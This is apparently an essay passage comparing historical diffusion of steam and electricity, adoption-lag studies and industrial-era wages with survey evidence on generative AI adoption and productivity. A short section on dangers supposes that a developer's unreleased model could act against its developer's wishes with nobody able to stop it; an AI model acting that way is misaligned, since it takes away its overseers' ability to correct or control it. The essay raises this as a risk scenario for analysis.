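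Meanwhile, toolmakers were still building machines for belts and pulleys. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors. Electricity was also hard to buy. In 1909 factories generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity, and they did not buy most of it from utilities until the next decade. As late as 1926 a General Electric engineer thought it was hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the conditions in a factory. Nobody kept count of which system factories used, so Devine infers from evidence like this that unit drive became the most common form of electric drive only after the First World War.

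### The surge of the 1920s

In a 1990 article comparing the electric dynamo with the computer, the economic historian Paul David gave the most widely quoted figures on the spread of electricity. In 1899, electric lamps lit about 3% of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. In 1940, only 78.7% of occupied housing units had electric light, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*.

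Factory productivity rose after a delay. In figures Devine reproduces, output per hour worked rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% between 1919 and 1929. Output per unit of capital, which had fallen for forty years, rose by half in the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) examines growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. In American manufacturing, this growth was less than 1% a year for about three decades, then more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

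The acceleration reached 13 of 14 broad groups of industries, so its cause must have been common to most manufacturers. Electricity is a good candidate, because output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most. But most manufacturers also faced a labour shortage. The war cut off mass immigration from Europe, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to other prices, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade before, which gave employers a strong reason to hire carefully and waste less of their workers' time. David and Wright think that the labour shortage and the new factories reinforced each other, in a decade when firms were investing heavily anyway.

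A forecaster who applies the forty-year delay to AI also carries over any effects of a world war and a change in immigration policy. Without those events, the productivity surge might have come earlier or later, and nobody can say by how much.

Part of the delay may also be an artefact of the statistics. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, points out that national accounts record what firms spend on learning to use a new technology but don't count the resulting know-how as output. If a firm takes ten of its hundred workers off production for a year to redesign the business, its measured output per worker drops by about a tenth, although it is building something valuable, and the gain appears in the figures only later. The more firms reorganise at once, the more this effect lowers measured productivity across the economy.

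### The S-curve

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve, as Zvi Griliches did in 1957 for hybrid maize in the American Midwest. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, give the usual formula:

Y = d1 / (1 + exp(−(d2 + d3·t)))

Here Y is the share of possible users who have adopted by time t, d1 is the ceiling the share approaches, d3 is the speed of adoption, and d2 shifts the curve earlier or later. Adoption is fastest when the share is half the ceiling.

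Economists have more than one explanation for the S-curve in adoption. People may learn about a technology from those who already use it, so adoption starts slowly and is fastest when there are many users and many non-users. Or firms may differ in size and skill, and each adopts the technology once it becomes worthwhile for a firm of its type. Either process can produce an S-curve, so a good fit to one is little evidence of what caused a delay.

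With a ceiling of 100%, the formula rearranges to

d2 + d3·t = ln(Y / (1 − Y))

The right-hand side is −2.94 when Y is 5% and zero when Y is 50%, so a technology that takes 20 years to go from 5% to 50% has a speed d3 of 2.94 / 20, or about 0.147 a year. The right-hand side rises by 4.39 between 10% and 90%, so at that speed the technology takes 4.39 / 0.147, or about 30 years, to go from 10% to 90%.

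Electric motors in American factories took about 20 years to cover that first stretch, so the next table compares this curve with the motors' share of the power driving machinery. The figure for 1904 comes from David and the others from Devine.

| Year | Actual share | S-curve with speed 0.147 |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Just under 5% | 5% |
| 1904 | 11% | 10% |
| 1909 | 25% | 19% |
| 1919 | 53% | 50% |
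| 1929 | 78% | 81% |

The fit is good, but it uses a midpoint that nobody knew in advance. Suppose a forecaster in 1909 had only the figures for 1899 and 1909. An S-curve through those two points with a ceiling of 100% gives 68% in 1919 and 93% in 1929, both too high. A curve through the same points with a ceiling of 50% gives 45% and 49%, both too low. The forecaster couldn't tell from the early data which ceiling was right. Modis's curve for internet use failed because its ceiling was too low.

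### Steam was slower, for a different reason

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. To find out when steam raised British productivity, Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, uses growth accounting, which divides economic growth among its sources. For stationary engines, the sort that drove mills and pumps, the calculation amounts to this:

contribution = s × growth in steam power per worker + yearly saving from cheaper steam

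The first term covers the spread of engines, and s is the engines' share of national income. The second term covers improvements in the engines, as a share of national income.

For 1870 to 1910, s was 2.2% and steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year, which gives about 0.09 percentage points. Over the same period the cost of running one horsepower for a year fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Multiplied by the 9.66 million horsepower in use at the end, that is a saving of about £38 million, or 1.84% of national income. Spread over forty years, it adds about 0.05 points a year. Stationary engines thus contributed about 0.14 points a year to the growth of output per worker. Crafts makes a similar estimate for railways, and the results for each period, in percentage points a year, are these:

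| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam had almost no measurable effect on productivity during the decades usually called the Industrial Revolution. Its contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, about 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent, and the contribution of stationary engines alone was largest after 1870. Railways raised productivity much sooner. The first major line opened in 1830, and within twenty years railways were adding more to growth than stationary engines ever did. The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on whether one counts from the arrival of the general technology or of a particular use of it.

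The method leaves out indirect benefits, such as those from factories clustering once they no longer needed a river. Crafts expects these to have been largest after 1850, so including them would strengthen the case for a late peak. The method also does not show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, since the money spent on engines would have gone into something else.

Much of the delay came from the engine itself. Watt's design worked at low pressure and needed about 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that took 5 pounds in the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 pounds early in the twentieth. For a Lancashire textile mill, steam power cost as much in 1830 as in 1800. Water remained competitive, and steam didn't catch up with it as a source of power until 1830. High-pressure engines didn't pay in textile mills until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Reorganisation explains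 little of the delay because, as Devine notes, manufacturers who switched from water to steam didn't have to redesign their factories nearly as much as electricity later required.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay to the people and organisations that adopt a technology, not to the technology itself. The history of electricity supports this view fairly well, since engineers knew about unit drive long before most factories had it. The history of steam supports it much less, because for decades the engines weren't good or cheap enough. A delay like steam's would be much shorter for a technology that improves quickly. Crafts makes a related point about computers, observing that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

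### Lags across countries

The figures so far cover only two technologies, steam and electricity, in two countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies and 166 countries. It estimates an average adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country, of 45 years.

Fink and colleagues updated this line of work for a 2026 report by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. They cover 31 technologies, from spinning machinery to 4G mobile networks, in 139 countries and find an average lag of 41 years. The average was 117 years for spindles, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. Taken alone, differences between technologies account for about 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries account for 28%. A forecaster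 therefore gains more from choosing the right comparison technology than from knowing which country is adopting the new one.

Productivity depends on intensity of use, meaning how much adopters use a technology, and adoption lags alone don't measure this. A count of adopting countries treats a country with one telephone per town the same as a country with one per household. A count of adopting factories likewise doesn't distinguish a factory with one motor from a factory with a thousand.

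To separate the lag from the intensity, Fink and colleagues fit each country's use of a technology to a curve that in simplified form is

y = b1 + b2·t + b3·ln(t − τ − D)

where y is the logarithm of the amount in use, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The quantity inside the last logarithm is the number of years since the technology arrived. If it arrived five years ago, the logarithm rises by 0.18 over the next year, and if it arrived fifty years ago, by only 0.02. A curve that is still bending sharply therefore points to a recent arrival, which lets the researchers estimate D even when nobody recorded the date. Some of the remaining difference in height between two countries' curves reflects income and general productivity. After allowing for these, the researchers treat what is left as a difference in intensity.

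By this measure, developing countries use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. The figure is 28% for telephones and 24% for cars. Among technologies invented before 1990, newer ones reached poorer countries sooner after their invention, but people there used them less, relative to people in rich countries, than they had used older ones.

Fink and colleagues say in their summary that lags have fallen from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure doesn't match their detailed estimates. The sample contains only two technologies from after 2000, 3G and 4G, with average lags of 7 and 2 years. Fifteen is closer to the average for everything invented since 1950, about 17 years.

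Lags have clearly become shorter, though probably by less than the newest figures suggest. The lag for solar power is measured from a laboratory cell in 1954, but the lag for 4G is measured only from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009. The data end in 2023, so a country that takes twenty years to get 4G can't yet appear in them. The mobile network data cover everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, which weakens the finding that poorer countries now use 4G more intensively than rich ones. In the whole sample, only 57% of the estimates were plausible and precise enough to keep.

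Taken at face value, the long-run trend implies that a technology invented in 1820 typically took about 77 years to reach a country, and that one invented in 2022 would take about 8. The trend therefore gives little support to forecasts that AI will take decades to reach most countries. The evidence for a delay of decades comes from what happens after a technology arrives. American factories, for example, had electric motors for a generation before their productivity rose much.

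These samples also contain only successes. Fink and colleagues deliberately chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. This excludes technologies that firms tried and then dropped, so the 41-year average measures how long a technology takes if it succeeds but doesn't measure its chance of succeeding. It also excludes technologies that governments or the public stopped early on, which are the cases needed to judge whether people can halt a technology that is starting to spread.

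### What held adoption back

Apart from the long time steam engines took to develop, the causes of delay fall into three groups, of which physical capital was the most visible. According to David and Wright, electrification was slow before the 1920s in large part because it was unprofitable to replace factories that still worked well enough on shafts and belts. Utilities found it easier to sell power to firms that were putting up new buildings, and some plants kept their old shafts until the 1960s. Power stations and transmission lines also took time to build. By David's figures, the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Such delays last until the old equipment wears out and the new networks are built.

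Factories reorganised slowly even where motors were available, because buying motors didn't by itself make a factory more productive. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free, since customers needed help to profit from them. Managers had to work out a new sequence for each product, and a good layout for a printing works was little help to a foundry. Some of this knowledge did spread. Henry Ford was deliberately open about the engineering of the assembly line, which other manufacturers then adopted quickly during the 1920s.

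Changes in skills and law are harder to date. David lists workforce skills, forms of legal property and regulation among the things that must change alongside a general-purpose technology, and expects the adjustment to take decades. American utilities grew faster once they had largely escaped regulation by individual towns and could build regional networks. In Britain, Kennedy and Delargy find in *The False Start* that the Lighting Act of 1882 inhibited investment in electricity but didn't stop entrepreneurs alert to the opportunity. WIPO still counts education, regulation and intellectual property rules among the main influences on how fast technologies spread.

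WIPO also finds that technologies spread fastest when they are cheap, modular and need little new infrastructure. Software that runs on computers a firm already owns fits that description, so forecasters have good reason to subtract the years that factory owners spent waiting for old plant to wear out. It is hard to calculate how much to subtract, because the obstacles overlapped. Even with cheap electricity, a factory in 1900 would still have had lathes built for belts, a building laid out around shafts, and managers who had never planned a factory any other way. Removing one obstacle shortens the delay only as far as the next one allows. For AI the next obstacle is probably reorganisation. The analogy is weakest there in one respect, because an AI system might help someone redesign a factory, which an electric motor couldn't do.

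## Whether AI is spreading on the historical timetable

In 1984 the US government began asking Americans in its Current Population Survey whether they used a personal computer, and in 2001 it added questions about the internet. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming now ask the same questions, in the same order, about generative AI. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that they wanted to compare its spread directly with that of the older technologies.

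Bick, Blandin and colleagues survey about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 online every quarter and weight the answers to match official survey data on age, education, employment and other characteristics. Respondents belong to a commercial panel and receive a small payment, so they may be more comfortable with computers than most people. But *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT use in the sample closely matched the results of a survey that sampled people by home address and included some without internet access.

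The three economists date each technology from its first mass-market product. They use August 1981 for the PC, when IBM launched its model, April 1995 for the internet, when it opened to commercial traffic, and November 2022 for generative AI, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By August 2024, 39.4% of respondents used generative AI, whereas PCs had reached about 20% after three years. The lead was much smaller at work, where NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* gives 28% for AI after two years and 25% for PCs after three. Much of AI's overall lead came from use at home, which doesn't require an employer's permission.

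In the working paper of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming wrote that workers had adopted generative AI as fast as the PC, but in the published version (2026) they wrote that workers had adopted it faster. Both versions describe late 2024, but the published estimates are higher. Any use rose from nearly 40% to 45%, use at work in the previous week from 23% to 27%, and the share of work hours assisted by AI from 1–5% to 1–7%. For August 2024 alone, the current data put any use at 44.6%, five points above the first report. Overall use grows by about ten points a year, so the revision equals about half a year of growth. A revision of that size could change the finding from roughly as fast as the PC to faster, and another could narrow the difference again.

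By May 2026, the share of working-age Americans who used AI at all had reached 62%, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a page that tracks several surveys. Nearly 90% of users use it every week, but only about a quarter use it daily, or roughly 15% of working-age Americans. Two of the surveys show use at work still rising towards 50%, but a third found a fall.

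### A curve through two points

The S-curve from the history of electric motors gives a rough way to compare speeds. With a ceiling of 100%, ln(Y / (1 − Y)) has to rise by 4.39 for the share of users Y to go from 10% to 90%. In the trio's series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, the share was 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 and 54.5% a year later:

ln(0.446 / 0.554) = −0.217

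ln(0.545 / 0.455) = 0.180

The log-odds of adoption rise by 0.397 a year. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% would take about 11 years (4.39 / 0.397), compared with about 30 for motors in American factories. The latest pair of figures a year apart, 51.9% and 61.8%, gives 10.8 years.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates are sensitive to sampling error and to the assumed ceiling on adoption. In the companion series on use at work, the share rose from 33.3% to 37.4% between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, which implies about 25 years to go from 10% to 90%. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, it rose from 35.1% to 45.2%, which implies about 10 years. Measured use at work fell by two points in late 2024. One unrepresentative sample can therefore move the estimate by more than a decade. If only 80% of people will ever use generative AI, the figures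 for overall use imply about 8 years to go from 10% to 90% of that ceiling.

More seriously, the curve gets the early years wrong. Extended backwards at a speed of 0.397 a year, it implies that 10% of working-age Americans had already used generative AI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. In reality the share went from almost nothing to about 45% in under two years, and then grew by about ten points a year. No S-curve of this kind fits both periods. The 11-year figure describes the recent pace, which would take use to 90% around 2030 if it continued. It is a poor guide to how the technology first spread.

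### Users and horsepower

The series for factory motors instead measures the share of the power driving machinery that came from electric motors, so larger motors counted for more. In the AI survey, a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. If someone in 1899 had asked manufacturers whether they used an electric motor for anything at all, the share saying yes would probably have been well above 5%.

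The nearest equivalent to electric motors' share of factory horsepower is the share of work hours in which people use AI, which was somewhere between 1% and 7% in late 2024. Electric motors supplied just under 5% of factory power in 1899, about sixteen years after American factories first used them. Even on this stricter measure, AI reached a similar level much sooner, two years after ChatGPT's release. The comparison still overstates AI's spread, because an hour of work with some help from a chatbot is mostly human work, whereas an electric motor supplied all the power for the machines it drove.

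Figures for firms are even harder to compare. In September 2023, when the Census Bureau first asked businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services, 3.7% said yes. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share had risen to about 10% by late 2025. The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. A forecaster who missed the change of wording would think adoption had nearly doubled in a few months.

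Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found an adoption rate of 69%. They note that recent estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census figure with the survey of workers for the end of 2025. TechInformed's explanations for the gap include the unit of analysis and what respondents know, since an owner may not know that half the staff use a chatbot. Gallup's February 2026 poll, reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026), also measured how often workers use AI.

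| Who or what is counted | What counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 18–64 | Any use of generative AI | 62%, May 2026 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| American employees | Any use of AI at work | 50%, February 2026 | Tech Newsday |
| American employees | Daily use of AI at work | 13%, February 2026 | Tech Newsday |
| Firms in four countries | The firm uses AI | 69%, around the end of 2025 | Yotzov and colleagues |
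| American firms | AI in any business function | 18%, end of 2025 | Allen |
| American work hours | Some help from generative AI | 1–7%, late 2024 | Bick, Blandin and Deming |

The best evidence on depth comes from asking people about particular tasks. Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asked which they did and which they used generative AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it. But no more than 70% of the people who did any given task used AI for it, and the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least half did in less than 3% of tasks. Bick and colleagues call this "widespread but shallow". They also found that experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks. If people learn to use AI once and then find further uses for it, adoption could deepen quickly without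 any increase in the number of users.

### The speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor expect shallow use. They argue that each stage between a laboratory result and a changed economy has its own speed limit, and Narayanan's World Bank slides list these limits. Researchers tend to herd around the same few ideas. Companies that build products face a last-mile problem, because a system that can do a task doesn't necessarily do it every time, and a model that can pass the bar exam can't necessarily do a lawyer's daily work. Early users have to learn what the product is good for and whether it is safe. Finally, organisations, laws and norms have to change, and this stage held up factory electrification.

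The limits on adoption are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. Makers of self-driving cars needed experience on real roads to make the cars safe, but couldn't put many on the road until they were safe. Narayanan thinks this problem now applies to AI more widely. AI developers have used up most of what their models could learn from the internet, so further learning has to come from use, and slow adoption would then also slow invention.

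This last claim has become less accurate in some fields. A computer can check a mathematical proof or test a piece of code, so developers can train a model on these tasks without customers. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, cites the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research. The claim is more accurate for nursing or policing, where nobody can score an attempt automatically and failures hurt people.

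The survey of tasks partly supports the argument about adoption. Researchers have scored occupations by how much of their work AI could in principle do, and these scores explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in actual use across occupations, depending on which score is used. If capability alone set the pace of adoption, the scores ought to explain more. Clerical workers use AI less than their scores predict, and Bick and colleagues suggest that compliance and data privacy rules are one reason. Use is also low in some care and safety work, possibly because of concerns about liability.

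Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the charts that show AI being adopted faster than the PC. In a passage of their essay that oliviahelens quotes, they note that when 40% of American adults used generative AI, it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. They put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which amounts to assuming that each assisted hour becomes 25% more productive. Spending a month's wages on a PC also showed more commitment than opening a free website does. They think generative AI may even have spread much more slowly than the PC once hours of use are taken into account.

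They are right about the charts. AI's low price makes a count of users weaker evidence that AI is useful to them, but it also removes an obstacle to adoption. Factory owners had to buy motors and rearrange their buildings, while an office worker already has a computer. oliviahelens argues that search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread within years, are better comparisons than the PC. She adds that surveys of adults miss companies whose software calls an AI model directly, with no employee choosing to use it.

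AI still needs hardware, but AI companies and their suppliers now buy it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2½% of GDP, more than the telecoms boom of the late 1990s reached. Carollo and colleagues find that this spending has raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs. A shortage of computing power would slow all users at once, which never happened to factories that each had their own steam engine.

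Existing networks also carry a new model to every customer on the day of its release, whereas power companies spent decades stringing wires. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a model can be available without being used, since people still have to change their habits. The networks also don't reach everyone. Orrell (2026) reports in *THE DAILY SCRAPE* that, according to the World Bank, 23.4% of formal firms use AI in India and 42.7% in the United States, and that electricity, broadband and skills are among the things that may hold India back.

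The most serious reply is that AI agents might do some of the reorganising. An agent can, for example, rewrite the old software that a company's other systems depend on. There is little evidence so far that agents are doing this at scale. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on such projects. Among respondents from large organisations, 40% said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own.

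### Whether output has followed

Software is the first place to look because programmers adopted AI early and record every step of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who took up an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of saved changes by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and finished releases by 30%. In four app stores, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

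Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, combine it with other people's work and decide to publish it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, which means that more of the first is a poor replacement for the second. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows how strong this effect is:

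output = (½ · C⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here C is the amount of code, H is the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it, and the exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Both C and H start at 1, so output does too. If AI doubles the code and people do no more reviewing, output rises by 21%. With unlimited code, it rises by only 26%. Better AI for coding therefore adds very little once the code has doubled, but AI that could take over the reviewing would remove the limit.

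In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests each completed. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that colleagues review before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers at the firm. Output barely changed when the order was given. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with practice, but the firm came close to doubling only in the tenth month. The gain came mostly in newer collections of code, with hardly any in old ones, much as electricity brought gains soonest in new factory buildings.

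Each reviewer's workload at the firm also doubled. Within months, automated review covered more pull requests than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes the firm later had to undo stayed flat, so the arrangement may be working, though some kinds of damage take longer to appear. The firm paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper limit than an average. Even so, the firm reorganised a line of work in ten months, which is very fast by the standards of 1900.

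AI has had much less visible effect in the wider economy. When Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives around the end of 2025, 89% reported that AI had no effect on their own firm's productivity over three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week and expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. In an October 2026 revision that Orrell summarises, 78% of firms used AI, and executives estimated that it had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth and would add 0.6. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that only a net 4% of firms expect to start using AI within three years, so most of the expected gain would have to come from deeper use by firms that already use it.

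An addition of 0.2 points is more than stationary steam engines ever added to British productivity growth, which Crafts estimates was at most 0.14 points a year. If the executives are right about the next three years, AI will soon contribute more than the 0.38 points a year that steam engines and railways together added at their peak. The executives may well be wrong, because they were guessing, while Crafts worked from records of horsepower and prices. People who have just paid for a technology also tend to think well of it.

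National statistics don't settle whether AI is spreading on the historical timetable. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small because the United States imports about three-quarters of the extra investment. It also comes entirely from spending, so it would be the same if the finished data centres turned out to be useless. Furman also sees signs that AI is making workers more productive, but calls them "debatable and not large". American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues find that most of the pickup predates generative AI, and CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the pickup disappears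 after adjusting for how intensively firms were using their existing capacity.

Firms that are reorganising would also look less productive than they are, as firms did in David's account of earlier technologies. So weak productivity figures four years after ChatGPT's release are compatible with gains that take ten or forty years to appear. But the number of users already seems to be growing too fast for a timetable of several decades.

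### Dangers that don't wait for adoption

The speed-limits argument is strongest for risks that require many people to use AI heavily, such as mass unemployment, doctors losing their skills because they rely on AI, and an economy that stops when one supplier fails. If heavy use takes thirty years to become common, governments will see the early cases and have time to respond.

A biological or cyber attack may need only one group with one capable system, so slow diffusion does little to prevent it. oliviahelens considers biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI. Some invented numbers show how little adoption such a disaster might require. Suppose that anyone with access to a certain AI capability has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a disaster with it. With n users acting independently, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

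1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

For a million users, about half a per cent of working-age Americans, this comes to 63%. For ten million, or 5%, it is above 99.9%. An adoption curve still looks almost flat at 5%.

Loss of control could require even fewer users. A developer runs a new model on its own computers before any customer has it, often for valuable work such as AI research. That model could act against its developer's wishes, with nobody able to stop it, before it had any outside users. Narayanan and Kapoor say most harm arises when people put AI to use, which includes a developer's own use. But a developer is a single organisation that already has the hardware and expertise and can start on the first day, so few of the usual limits on the speed of adoption apply.

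Defenders of the normal-technology view can reply that terrorists face the last-mile problem as much as start-ups do. Someone with a chatbot's recipe for a pathogen must still buy equipment, learn laboratory technique and fail repeatedly. This is a good reason to keep the one-in-a-million figure low, and perhaps to make it much lower. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because the whole operation is software and a failed attempt sets the attacker back little.

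Slow adoption can add to the danger, because defenders face more delays than attackers do. A hospital needs a budget, a legal review and trained staff before it lets AI search its systems for weaknesses, while a criminal with the same model can start the same day. Narayanan recommends in his slides that governments promote the diffusion of AI rather than its invention. People who fear catastrophe also have reason to want AI to spread faster among hospitals, water companies and other likely targets.

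## What industrialisation predicts for workers

The prediction that AI will change work without ending it relies on two hundred years of history, but a working life lasts about forty years. A young British worker in 1800 would have cared mostly about the next few decades, and economic historians still argue over how workers fared in those decades.

### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English industrialists who grew rich while their workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) used the title phrase for the early decades of British industrialisation, when output per worker rose much faster than real wages, meaning wages adjusted for prices. By his figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, and the real wage by 12%. Between 1800 and 1830, real wages didn't grow at all on average. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker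 rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

Allen explains both periods with one mechanism. New machines raised the demand for capital, which was scarce, so its yearly return rose from about 10% to more than 20%. Capital owners saved part of their profits and invested in more machines and buildings. By the middle of the century, investment had caught up with the technology, and from then on wages kept pace with output. If this is right, a similar pause in wage growth could follow any technology that needs a lot of new capital.

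Other historians blame the stagnation on bad luck. Harvests failed, the Napoleonic Wars made food expensive, and until 1846 the Corn Laws kept out cheap foreign grain. None of that would recur with AI. Allen accepts that these things happened, but his model reproduces the stagnation and the recovery without them.

### The handloom weavers

Spinning machines helped handloom weavers at first. Early in the eighteenth century it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn, and by about 1795 it took 300. The supply of cheap yarn raised demand for weavers, and weaving was easy to learn and could be done at home. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes a golden age from about 1780 to 1800, when thousands of people took up the trade, many of them former spinners.

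Weavers' average pay then fell from 240 old pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food between 1797 and 1804, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, and 103 pounds between 1818 and 1825.

While handloom weavers' pay fell, their number rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, and it stayed near that level until the early 1830s. Anyone judging the trade by its number of jobs would have thought it was thriving. Some weavers stayed because they hated factory discipline, but most had nowhere better to go. Factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, machines already did most of the spinning, and landowners had enclosed much of the common land. The decline from peak pay took about 45 years, longer than most careers, and by 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers remained.

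The power loom was probably not the only cause of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Their pay had already fallen by more than half by 1820, when Britain had about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 handloom weavers. The trade had also gained 56,000 people since 1806, so weavers were competing with one another. The case is therefore as much a warning about workers who lack alternatives as about machines.

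### Slow wages or slow growth

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, calls the effect on the weavers devastating but denies that they were typical. He also corrects Allen's arithmetic, showing that Allen's method gives a 39% rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840, not 46%.

His main objection concerns prices. Dividing wages by the prices of what workers buy gives their standard of living. To find how much of the national income went to labour, one has to divide wages by the prices of what the country produces:

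labour's share = (wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker

The two sets of prices moved apart because Britain's exports, cotton cloth above all, were rapidly becoming cheaper. Between 1800 and 1840 wages rose by 34.2% when measured against output prices and by 16.3% when measured against consumer prices, while output per worker rose by 26.4%. Labour's share in 1800 was 55.8%, so the two measures give these shares for 1840:

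55.8% × 1.342 / 1.264 = 59.2%

55.8% × 1.163 / 1.264 = 51.3%

The second is close to Allen's estimate, because in 2009 he had no annual figures for output prices and used consumer prices instead. Crafts gives both series for labour's share:

| Year | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Real wage at consumer prices (1770 = 100) | Labour's share, Crafts | Labour's share, Allen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 61.0% | 56.5% |
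| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 59.0% | 48.3% |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 59.2% | 49.0% |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 60.2% | 44.4% |

On Crafts's figures, the owners of capital gained mainly at the expense of landlords. Profits rose from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, and land rents fell from 21.8% to 8.5%. Wages grew slowly because output per worker rose by less than 0.4% a year until 1830. Population was also growing about three times as fast as before 1770. In earlier centuries, such population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise was a good result.

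Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not a precedent for a traumatic shock from labour-saving machines. It therefore gives little reason either to fear that AI will enrich owners at workers' expense or to be confident that it won't, because productivity grew slowly for sixty years and the period can't show how workers fare when it rises quickly. His figures still show some of the pause in living standards, with average real earnings rising by less than 5% over a working life from 1800 to 1830.

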